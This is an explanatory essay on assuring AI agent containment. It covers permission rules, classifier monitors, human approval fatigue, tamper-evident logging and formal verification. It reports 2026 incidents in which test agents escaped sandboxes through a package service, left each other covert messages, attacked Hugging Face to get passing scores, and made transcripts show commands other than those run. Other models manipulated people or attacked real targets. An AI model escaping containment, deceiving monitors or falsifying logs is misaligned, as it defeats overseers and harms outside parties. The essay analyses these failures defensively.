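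Users make similar mistakes when they write rules themselves. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. Someone who allows an interpreter probably means to let the agent run its scripts. But a Python program can delete files or open connections, so the rule permits almost everything, and even a fully verified engine would enforce it as written. Auto mode ignores such rules because they are so broad.

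The labels on a product's settings can mislead people too. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude sometimes created a draft email without asking. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not choose to be asked every time.

Tether's approach partly solves this problem. Few people could read 24 interacting rules and be sure that they keep customer records inside the company. The single statement "secret data stays on the local network" is much easier to judge, and Lean can check that the 24 rules imply it. The shop's owners would still have to label the customer table as secret. If they forgot, the proof would remain valid, but the table could still leave the network.

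Learned monitors also have trouble judging intentions. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 17% of just 52 real actions, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, when one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed change, the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the code's shared history. A written rule against overwriting shared history would have stopped that action, but it would also stop the agent when the user wanted the overwrite.

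### Asking a person instead

When no rule settles a request, the engine can ask the developer. In March 2026, Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code, and by August the rate had risen to 97%. That rate alone doesn't show whether people read the prompts, but Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

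Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. On this test, the probability of failure on demand was about 86% for a person and 11% for the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than the shop's developer would have. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Still, the difference is too large for either point to explain easily.

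Adding a person behind the classifier would have helped less than these rates suggest. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of them. If people and the classifier had failed independently, the testers should have stopped about 16. The commands the classifier missed also seem to have been harder for people to recognise.

Anthropic credits the sandbox with an 84% cut in prompts, based on its own internal use. That figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, although the testers' decline over long sessions gives some reason to hope they do.

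Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run an individual action, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Some of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may prefer another approach. Even so, the shop might get more scrutiny from its developer by asking for approval of a plan that lists the files and hosts the agent will use, and then having a policy engine enforce that list.

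## What does a tamper-evident log establish?

Suppose the developer approves a plan, the policy engine enforces it, and a month later some of the shop's customer records turn up on a public website. The owners will want to check the log to see whether the agent sent them, but the log is poor evidence either way if the agent or an employee could have edited it in the meantime.

A tamper-evident log is one in which people can detect later alteration or deletion. Its owners usually want it to support four separate claims:

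- Integrity: nobody has changed or removed an entry since the software wrote it.
- Completeness: every relevant action has an entry.
- Attribution: each entry identifies the person or program behind the action.
- Timely use: someone reads the entry and responds before it is too late.

Cryptography supports the claim that a log's entries have not been altered since they were recorded. Whether the log is complete depends on complete mediation, which means that every relevant action must pass through the system that records it. Identifying who took an action depends on how the company manages accounts and keys, and using the log in time depends mostly on people.

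### Chaining the entries

In a paper laboratory notebook, numbered and sewn-in pages make tampering visible. A digital file has no such protection. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes a substitute that relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short digest of fixed length. A digest is quick to compute, but finding two different files with the same digest is infeasible.

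In a hash chain, the digest of each entry also covers the digest before it. If *e*ᵢ is the entry and *d*ᵢ its digest, then

*d*ᵢ = H(*d*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Say the shop's log has 100 entries and someone rewrites entry 40, which recorded an upload. Digest 40 no longer matches the entry. Correcting digest 40 makes digest 41 wrong, and so on to the end of the log, so an auditor who recomputes the chain will find the break.

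However, computing the digests requires no secret, so someone who controls the whole file can recompute digests 40 to 100 and produce a chain as valid as the old one. Truncation is even easier, because the first 90 entries of a valid chain also form a valid chain. Haber and Stornetta recognised that a forger could still prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

The remedy is to give the latest digest to an outsider. If an auditor holds digest 100, a forger would need a different history that ends in the same digest, which is infeasible to find. A log truncated before entry 100 would have no digest 100. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) suggests publishing digests in newspaper advertisements, since libraries preserve copies in many places. A published digest commits the log's operator to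 every earlier entry without revealing any of them. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), a company called Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and its digests have appeared in the *New York Times*.

Recent designs for AI agents need the same outside copy. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a service that adds each decision about an agent's tools to a hash chain. An administrator with enough access could still rewrite the entire chain, and others could detect this only by comparing it with a digest held elsewhere, such as in storage that forbids overwriting. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues more generally that a log kept inside the operator's systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

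Entries written since the last outside copy remain exposed. If the shop sends out a digest once a day, a forger has up to a day's entries to work with. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, reduced this exposure for machines that are rarely online. The logging machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine. It uses the key to compute an authentication code for the first entry, replaces the key with its hash, and erases the old one:

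*A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ)

It repeats this after every entry. An attacker who takes over after entry 60 gets key 61 but can't work out keys 1 to 60, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. The attacker therefore can't forge the entries those keys protect. The attacker can delete them, but the trusted machine will notice at the next contact.

From entry 61 on, the log contains whatever the attacker wants. Schneier and Kelsey thought no security measure could change that. They added that this machinery is unnecessary if the logging machine has a permanent, reliable connection to the trusted one, because it can then send each entry as it occurs. A coding agent is online nearly all the time, so the shop can probably send its entries this way instead.

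### Proofs for a billion entries

A chain is slow to check. To confirm that one upload is in the log, an auditor has to recompute every digest from that entry to one the auditor already trusts. A Merkle tree makes this much faster by hashing the entries in pairs. With eight entries, *e*0 to *e*7, it looks like this:

```
                  root
              /          \
         h0123            h4567
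         /   \            /   \
      h01     h23      h45     h67
      / \     / \      / \     / \
    h0   h1 h2   h3  h4   h5 h6   h7
```

Each h in the bottom row is the hash of one entry, and each hash in the rows above is computed from the two directly below it. For instance, h45 = H(h4, h5). The root therefore depends on all eight entries.

Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to know whether *e*5 is in the log. The log's operator supplies *e*5 and an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes, h4, h67 and h0123. The auditor hashes *e*5 to get h5, combines it with h4 to get h45, combines that with h67 to get h4567, and combines that with h0123 to get a root. If this matches the root the auditor already had, *e*5 is in the log.

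Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, a proof for a log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. Proofs in a working system are a little larger. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that a prototype tested on 80 million events produced proofs of 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

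The auditor also needs to know that today's log is yesterday's log with entries added at the end. Suppose the auditor saved the root when there were six entries, and there are now eight. The operator supplies h0123, h45 and h67. The auditor checks that

old root = H(h0123, h45)

new root = H(h0123, H(h45, h67))

If both lines are true, the first six entries are unchanged. This is a consistency proof. An operator who had altered *e*2 would need h0123 to have different values in the two lines. The auditor needs to keep only the latest root, not a copy of the log.

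Crosby and Wallach assume that the operator is completely untrustworthy, and they stress that the mathematics is useless unless someone runs these checks. An operator who knows that nobody will ever audit a new entry can change it without risk. By their definition, a log that nobody audits is not tamper-evident, even if its hashes are good.

### Certificate Transparency and split views

The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which protects web browsing. A website proves its identity with a certificate from one of many certificate authorities, any of which can issue a false one. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Certificate Transparency was developed in response, and its current specification is *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling. Authorities submit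 certificates to public Merkle-tree logs, and many browsers refuse a certificate unless the operators of at least two logs have promised to include it. Website owners can then check the logs for certificates they never requested.

A dishonest operator can still keep two trees, showing the victim's browser one that contains the false certificate and the website's owner one that doesn't. The inclusion and consistency proofs for each tree are valid, so the victim and the owner can discover this split view only by comparing roots. Laurie and colleagues don't specify how to compare them, and accept that users must therefore trust each log to some extent.

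Independent parties called witnesses address this problem by checking, each time a log issues a new root, that the new version only adds entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains that witnesses who coordinate can keep all users on the same version of the log. If users accept only roots that several witnesses have signed, a dishonest operator has to corrupt those witnesses too. Newer logs derived from Certificate Transparency have stronger protection against split views, according to Valsorda, and their users check inclusion proofs instead of relying on promises of inclusion.

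Outside auditors have caught faults in logs. In July 2025, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (Valenta, 2025) announced that Cloudflare was withdrawing a new group of logs from consideration by Chrome because one of them was missing data. The Chrome team had reported the fault, but credited Andrew Ayer with discovering it.

*Right to History* (2026) applies the same kind of log to AI agents' actions at the operating-system level. Such protection is still rare. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that only two of the approaches they surveyed kept tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

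### An intact log with entries missing

Suppose the shop's harness writes the log, and the owners want to confirm that a person approved every email the agent sent. The agent might have sent three emails, all approved and all logged. Or it might also have sent a fourth without approval, which the harness left out of the log. The entries, digests, signatures and published roots would be identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only this log can't tell whether a person approved every email.

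Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that if the audited party alone writes the records and could have omitted a violation, no sound method can confirm from those records that every action followed the rules. Refuting that claim is easier, since one well-documented violation is enough.

In *Hearsay* (2026), Zhao reports that researchers added 28 omissions and fabrications to the logs that real harnesses keep about themselves. As expected, a hash chain over those logs flagged none of them, and a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The paper also found 33 misleading records, out of 395, that nobody had planted. Most were misleading because the harness had dropped some of the model's tool calls. One harness, SWE-agent, produced 31 of the 33, so the overall rate depends heavily on which harnesses the researchers chose.

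A complete log therefore requires a component that every action must pass through and that the agent can't control. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design in which one component decides whether to accept each change to the system's state, and every decision produces exactly one log entry. The added delay can be small. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action in advance and making a tamper-evident record of it.

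The shop already has a proxy that can keep its own list of connections, and ordinary code can compare that list with the harness's log. If a connection has no log entry, the harness missed it. A log entry with no matching connection may be fabricated or may record a failed attempt. If the agent finds a route that avoids both the proxy and the harness, connections made that way will not appear in either list.

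An entry can also lack necessary detail. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but not the query or the data that came back. They show that if a rule depends on a field that no entry contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events the log holds. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that harm usually comes from a sequence of actions, so the log must preserve, in order, what the agent retrieved, which policy the framework checked and whom it consulted.

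*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a log that records events most logs omit, such as when the harness shortens a transcript or rolls back to an earlier state. For the shop, such an entry could show when the instruction "don't push anything until I've looked" disappeared from what the model and the classifier could see. The tests so far used deliberately introduced faults, not live agents in production.

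A more detailed log is more dangerous. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain personal data, the model's reasoning and details of access tokens, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. *aiAuthZ* partly solves this by building its chain from digests of the sensitive content rather than the content itself, so the company can erase old customer data and still verify the chain.

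### Whose action was it?

A digital signature shows that someone had a particular key, but not who was using it at the time or whether that person meant to approve what happened.

Zhao illustrates the difference with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's written policy is more exact. Before the agent sends an email with an attachment, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's digest. A grant is a permission recorded by a separate authorization server. For one email to a press address, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window under an employee's account, but the server has no matching grant. If the server's log is complete, that email broke the policy and the firm's claim is false for the month.

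In another part of the example, the mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists three. A person may have used the same account, so nobody can tell who sent the fourth. The shop could avoid this by giving the agent its own account, which requires no cryptography.

One draft standard for agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum list of fields leaves out arguments such as an email's recipient. Even a perfect record of approval doesn't establish what the approver understood, as Anthropic's experiment showed when testers approved dangerous commands.

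### Reading the log in time

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish three strategies for dependable systems. Fault avoidance keeps faults out, fault tolerance stops a fault from causing a failure, and failure management limits the damage and helps the system recover. A log prevents nothing by itself and belongs mainly to failure management. They caution that failure management is not directly applicable where the harm would be irreversible or otherwise of great consequence to society, though they see a use for the same techniques in early warning and detecting near misses.

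The chance that a log leads someone to stop a harmful action is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(recorded) × P(examined) × P(recognised) × P(acted on in time)

Suppose the shop records everything the agent does and reviews half of it. Reviewers recognise 60% of the harmful actions they see, and the owners act in time on 40% of those. With these made-up figures, the result is

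1 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12

Even with a perfect log, 88% of harmful actions run to completion. Stronger cryptography can't lower that figure, because the first factor is already 1. Reviewing everything would raise the share stopped from 12% to 24%.

The last factor depends on how fast the harm happens. An agent can send out the customer table in seconds, so the owners will almost certainly be too late to stop it. A bug in the refund code does no damage until the shop releases the new version, which may leave days to find it, but the bug is much harder to recognise than the upload. A log read too late to prevent harm is still useful for working out which records leaked, replacing stolen keys and closing the route, but the product of these factors does not include those uses.

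A failure at Cloudflare shows how low the second factor can be even at a company with the right expertise. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service, without permission. All twelve appeared in public logs. Cloudflare runs such logs and sells a service that monitors them, but it concedes in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it failed to monitor its own address properly. Its system didn't raise alerts for certificates of that type, and it had left alerts off for some of its domains because there were too many. When outsiders noticed the certificates in September 2025, Cloudflare misrouted two of their reports before its staff picked up a third.

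Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, and Fina said they were for internal testing. The certificates were logged partly by luck, because most programs that use the service don't require a certificate to be in a log.

Cloudflare's customers also had trouble with the volume of alerts. *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, by Yang and Nakarikanti, describes one customer who turned the alerts off after realising that they had stopped reading them. Most alerts were about routine renewals by Cloudflare itself. The company now compares the digest of each certificate's public key with the digests of the keys it generated, and sends an alert only if none match. Ordinary software can check a log in this way for any factual question, such as whether an email's recipient is on a list.

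Whether an edit hides a deliberate flaw is not that kind of question, and agents produce far more entries than people can read. Companies therefore often have a learned monitor do the reading. Suppose that is how the shop reviews half of its agent's actions, and that without the monitor its staff could read only one in a hundred. If they were equally good at recognising harm and equally quick to act, the result would fall from 0.12 to

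1 × 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0024

Nearly all of the original 0.12 thus depends on the monitor as well as the log. The monitor would have nothing to read without the log, so neither deserves all the credit. A safety case that lists the whole 12% under "tamper-evident logging" presents the work of a trained model as the work of ordinary software. (The last factor also depends on people, who sometimes see a warning and do nothing.)

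Containment can make it harder to use logs promptly. Cowork's virtual machine, for example, keeps out a company's security software. If administrators collect Cowork's event logs every hour, an hour may pass before anyone can detect an attack. The company also loses a second record of the agent's actions, written by software the agent doesn't control.

Making a component easier to audit can also mean giving up containment. Anthropic says it moved Cowork's local tool servers out of the virtual machine partly because they were harder to audit inside it, but the boundary no longer contains them. For harms that a boundary can block outright, such as a connection to an unlisted host, the shop should usually prefer the boundary, because it works even if nobody is watching.

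### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be built so that it can log events automatically for as long as it exists. According to Zhao, under a July 2026 amendment, this logging requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. An agent that updates an online shop's code probably doesn't, but one that ranks job applicants might.

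Article 12 requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could therefore have the required recording capability and still be unable to show that its log is complete. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A log of their approvals is not evidence that they can do either.

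Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. In September 2026, an international standard on AI system logging was at the final-draft stage, and a European one was awaiting approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has also called for logs that agents can't tamper with. Zhao recommends going further by naming a second, independent log writer for every class of consequential action and routinely comparing the two records.

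## Do these parts hold against models that find new software flaws?

The evidence that gVisor or a virtual machine will hold is mostly that people have tried to break it and failed. In 2026, AI models began finding flaws in such software on their own, and some escaped from environments that their developers had meant to be closed. In May, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes. The best-documented incident happened in July.

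### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well models could attack software, and OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards to show the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes and should have had no access to the internet or to each other. They could install software packages through one internal service, Artifactory, which could download packages from the internet. The shop agent's package registry has much the same role.

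The dates below follow the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left a first message for other agents on Artifactory | – |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | – |
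| June 27 | Went on using Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test but advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt Artifactory |
| July 7 | – | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| July 8 | Reached the internet by a new route | – |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 |
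| July 19 | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | After an alert, OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | – | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and announced it publicly |

(OpenAI's shorter account lists the rebuild under July 8, but the technical report has the new Artifactory online early on July 6.)

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score.

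METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts themselves. Their dates for the July messages and the attack match OpenAI's. Their investigation did not cover the signs in May, the safeguards or OpenAI's response, so the evidence on those comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

Any bound on failures depends on the number of attempts. The shop's calculation assumed fifty separate attempts a year. Here hundreds of agents worked at once, and when one found a way through, the others could use it.

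### What failed

The main fault lay in the allowed service, Artifactory. The agents didn't need to exploit a flaw to send their first messages, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential that could write to Artifactory. According to METR, Artifactory also isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. To reach the internet, the agents exploited flaws in Artifactory, some of them previously unknown. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand without finding these flaws.

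Isolation code failed too. On July 9, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls, the second layer of defense, blocked the attempt. It got out only by going through Artifactory.

Configuration was partly at fault. Many unrelated jobs used the same Artifactory credential, and the machine that agents took over on July 19 ran a version of Linux with a known flaw. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) criticises OpenAI for rebuilding Artifactory without fixing that flaw, which had been public for weeks.

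OpenAI also recorded the activity and partly recognised it, but responded too late. Forty days passed between the first internet access through Artifactory and the security incident of July 5. Responders on June 27 had identified both the messages and the network route, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. On July 19, the first shutdowns came five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a host machine.

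The rebuild is the most discouraging part for anyone hoping to assure a service like Artifactory. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable routes it knew of, withdrew the shared credential and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. The agents reached the internet again within about a day of the tests resuming. Fixing the known faults gave little evidence about the unknown ones, as one would expect from Littlewood and Strigini's data.

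METR also found signs, in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, that an agent had made the transcript show a different command from the one that ran. Every case METR saw was a small test, but it could not rule out better-hidden cases. A hash chain can't reveal entries that were false from the start.

### The repairs

OpenAI first blocked all outbound network access from these sandboxes on July 20, and later removed Artifactory from the environment. Its long-term design runs high-risk code in virtual machines, with separate network limits at the sandbox and the cluster, so that one compromised service should not open a way out. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, Artifactory's developer later fixed nine flaws, eight of them credited to OpenAI researchers.

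Some of the repairs rely on learned monitors rather than ordinary software. OpenAI now requires these monitors to read the reasoning of its stronger models whenever the models use tools in training or evaluations. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after using hindsight from the incident to make the monitors better at catching this behaviour.

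The repairs have not ended the problem. According to Green, OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model in September after an agent reached an outside chatbot through another ordinary network service.

### Tests with the network open

Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) describes both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as breaking through a sandbox, but in Anthropic's case the network was already open. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and, at the end of July, disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April.

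According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. In six runs, it attacked real organisations as if they were part of the exercise. In one incident, it published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems before automated scanners had it removed an hour later.

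The configuration was at fault, and so were the people who did not notice the error for months. The first check on a reviewer's list, having the agent attempt a harmless connection that the rules forbid, would have exposed it in seconds. Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is not a sandbox failure rate, because those six runs had no working network limit that could have failed.

Moody (2026) reports that in July, agents in cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. The Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, and that no harm resulted. The test ran with internet access enabled and safeguards against hacking disabled. No isolation code failed, so this incident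 too came from how the test was configured.

In response, the Institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, so a more accurate prompt would have been a poor substitute for a network limit, at least with that model.

Moody also describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did, which is a failure of human response whatever the technical cause.

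### How much models can break

The incidents had several causes, so tests of the software itself show more clearly what models can do. In tests with SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark published in March 2026, language models could identify and exploit weaknesses that its developers had added to container sandboxes. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that these two OpenAI models, unaided, compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Safeguards were off, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

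Anthropic's "excellent" rating for virtual machines now needs a qualification. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an August test by the security company Trail of Bits, in which a model built for cybersecurity succeeded often enough to convince the tester that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain such an agent. The tester concluded that these machines expose too much code to attack, and even running one with a display adds more.

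None of these tests targeted a formally verified component, and there is a reason to expect a different result there. As before, let *p* be the probability that a component has no dangerous fault. Let *f* be the chance that an attacker finds and uses a fault if there is one. The component then holds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*) × *f*

A more capable model raises *f* but doesn't change *p*. For a mainstream kernel, *p* is practically zero, so the kernel holds 99% of the time if *f* is 1%, but only 10% of the time if better attackers raise *f* to 90%. For a small component with a *p* of 95%, the same change lowers the figure only from 99.95% to 95.5%. The values of *f* are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

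Large unverified programs have always had exploitable flaws. They were tolerably safe because few people could find them and the work was slow, but models are removing that protection.

### The dispute over sandboxing

Some commentators blame poor sandboxes more than capable models. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks an openly available model from 2025 could have managed this kind of escape with suitable tools, and that the news surprised only people who had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. The chief executive of the software vendor Coder argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that events would have gone very differently in a properly configured sandbox. Martin Alderson also criticises lax sandboxing, though he accepts that OpenAI may yet explain its choices.

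Much of the record supports them. Anthropic's incident and the Institute's both came from configuration, and the shared credential and the unpatched kernel were avoidable. The July 8 escape fits less well, because OpenAI had just tightened the configuration and the agents got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. Ptacek's side could reply that a proper sandbox would never have had a live connection to a service as complex as Artifactory, and OpenAI did cut that connection on July 20. The remaining disagreement is over whether an agent can do its job without the service, which will vary by task.

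James Mickens, whose group proposed the Guillotine hypervisor, wants stronger isolation. In the Harvard Gazette interview, he recalls that as recently as last year some people dismissed such work as a defence against science fiction. He also favours openness, because more people examining a system will find more of its problems, but he understands why OpenAI might not want to publish a detailed description of its sandboxes.

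The design from Mickens and colleagues might well have helped on July 9 and July 19, when agents took control of the machines they were running on. It would have helped less on July 8, when the agents got out by a permitted route, because any hypervisor has to let some requests through so that agents can install packages.

In a passage Willison quotes, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package store, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. OpenAI describes one agent that had doubts about attacking Hugging Face but went ahead after another agent's message told it to. Green argues that personal assistants connected by email, chat and shared documents would have everything needed for a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm could spread even if every assistant's sandbox worked perfectly,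 because reading messages is part of an assistant's job.

This is a good reason to doubt that sandboxing is sufficient, and it has little to do with software flaws. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, says that a sandbox determines whether an agent can reach a resource, but separate controls have to determine what the agent may do once it gets there. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

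Moon and Varshney claim that a proof about a boundary doesn't weaken as models improve. The events of 2026 are consistent with that claim, but such a proof covers only the interface. Suppose OpenAI had proved that its sandboxes could connect only to Artifactory. That theorem could have remained true throughout July, while the agents used Artifactory to attack Hugging Face.

A more useful theorem needs a narrower rule, such as "the agent receives these named packages and can send nothing". The shop could enforce this without a live service by having ordinary code download the new library onto a read-only disk before the agent starts. The agent would have no connection to the registry, so it couldn't use the registry's flaws to get out, though the library itself could still contain something harmful. This approach works well for a known update, but it would hinder an agent that has to try several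 libraries to find a suitable one.

### Models as auditors and provers

Defenders, like attackers, can use models to find software flaws. OpenAI has used its own models to search its critical infrastructure for vulnerabilities, and it is building tools that continuously test its isolation. It argues that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because production systems change quickly and several harmless-looking changes can together open a gap.

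Defenders have some advantages. They have the source code, they can look for flaws before an attacker arrives, and a single fix can protect every user of a program. An audit by the model an attacker will use should remove many of the flaws the attacker would have found, which lowers *f* in the formula. The audit barely changes *p* for a large program, because removing nine flaws from a program with hundreds still leaves hundreds. The next model may also find flaws that this one missed.

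If the auditor is one of the models that the safeguards have to contain, it may also hide flaws it finds, since a model that is trying to do harm has a reason to hide them. Engineers can reproduce and fix the flaws it reports, but if it reports none, they have only its word that it found none.

Formal proof avoids this problem because a proof checker such as Dafny or Lean accepts correct proofs and rejects incorrect ones, whoever wrote them. An untrusted model can therefore raise *p* by writing proofs, though not by auditing.

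Cost used to be the main obstacle to verification. At the $127 per line that Klein and colleagues expected for a new kernel, a 500-line network filter would cost about $64,000 to build and verify. A company that trains large models could easily pay that, though it is a lot for an online shop. Moon and Varshney's pipeline suggests that models can now do much of the work for small programs, although people still have to check that the rule forbids something.

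### Safeguards that models write

AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so they probably write much of the software used to contain them. That software still counts as ordinary, but if a model writes a proxy and nobody examines it closely, its owners have no basis for a high *p*, even though the proxy looks the same as one written by hand.

A harmful model could also plant a subtle flaw in the proxy, as the shop agent could in the refund code. But the proxy's job is much easier to specify, since "connect only to hosts on this list" is nearly a specification. A checker can test the code against that rule and reject code that breaks it, whether or not the flaw was deliberate. The code also needs a separate check that it does nothing else harmful, because a proof about connections might not cover an extra function that, for example, writes passwords to a file.

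Models also change code faster than people do. Each change weakens the evidence from past operation, because that evidence comes from an older version. Proofs are easier to keep current. Dafny checked each path through Moon and Varshney's small agents in about two seconds, so a company could require a fresh check before every release. The agent must not be able to change the rule, the checker or the step that runs the checker, because it could then get a bad proxy approved.

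### What "assurable" can still mean

For large unverified code, such as Linux or an ordinary hypervisor, a reviewer can still claim, for example, that on 5 December a particular version had no known flaw that a sandboxed program could reach, and that a named model with a stated budget failed to get out in 200 attempts. Such a claim lets a company compare products and gives it a reason to remove displays and other features that the agent doesn't need. But like a test result for a learned monitor, the claim goes out of date when a better attacker appears, even if the software hasn't changed.

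A company that relies on such code should plan for its failure, mainly by keeping valuable things out of the sandbox. But companies are under pressure to give models more access. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

Adding layers helps, and OpenAI recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective. Independence is hard to establish, though. On July 9 the virtual machine and the network controls were separate software, but both allowed access to Artifactory, so a flaw there defeated both.

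Small verified code supports a stronger claim, that a component obeys a stated rule for every possible input if its listed assumptions hold. The claim remains valid as models improve, though a change to the code or configuration, or a failed assumption, can invalidate it. Assumptions about hardware deserve particular suspicion because processors are large, complicated and mostly unverified, and models may learn to find flaws in them too.

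The claim also depends on the whole trusted base being sound. If a verified proxy runs on the same Linux kernel as the agent, an agent that takes over the kernel can bypass the proxy, and the *p* for the network limit as a whole is close to zero. The shop can avoid this by putting the proxy on a separate small machine that carries the agent's only connection. The agent's own machine can then run ordinary Linux, despite its flaws. Even an agent with complete control of that machine would have to send every request through the proxy's few thousand lines of code, which are worth proving correct because the agent has no means to alter them.

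## How can risk reduction be divided between ordinary software and learned monitors?

Suppose the shop puts its proxy on a separate machine and also has a classifier check the agent's commands. Engineers can verify the proxy, but they can only test the classifier. If an insurer asks how much of the protection comes from each, the owners have to combine a classifier that certainly fails sometimes with a proxy that may have no faults. Engineers assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had the same problem in the early 1990s.

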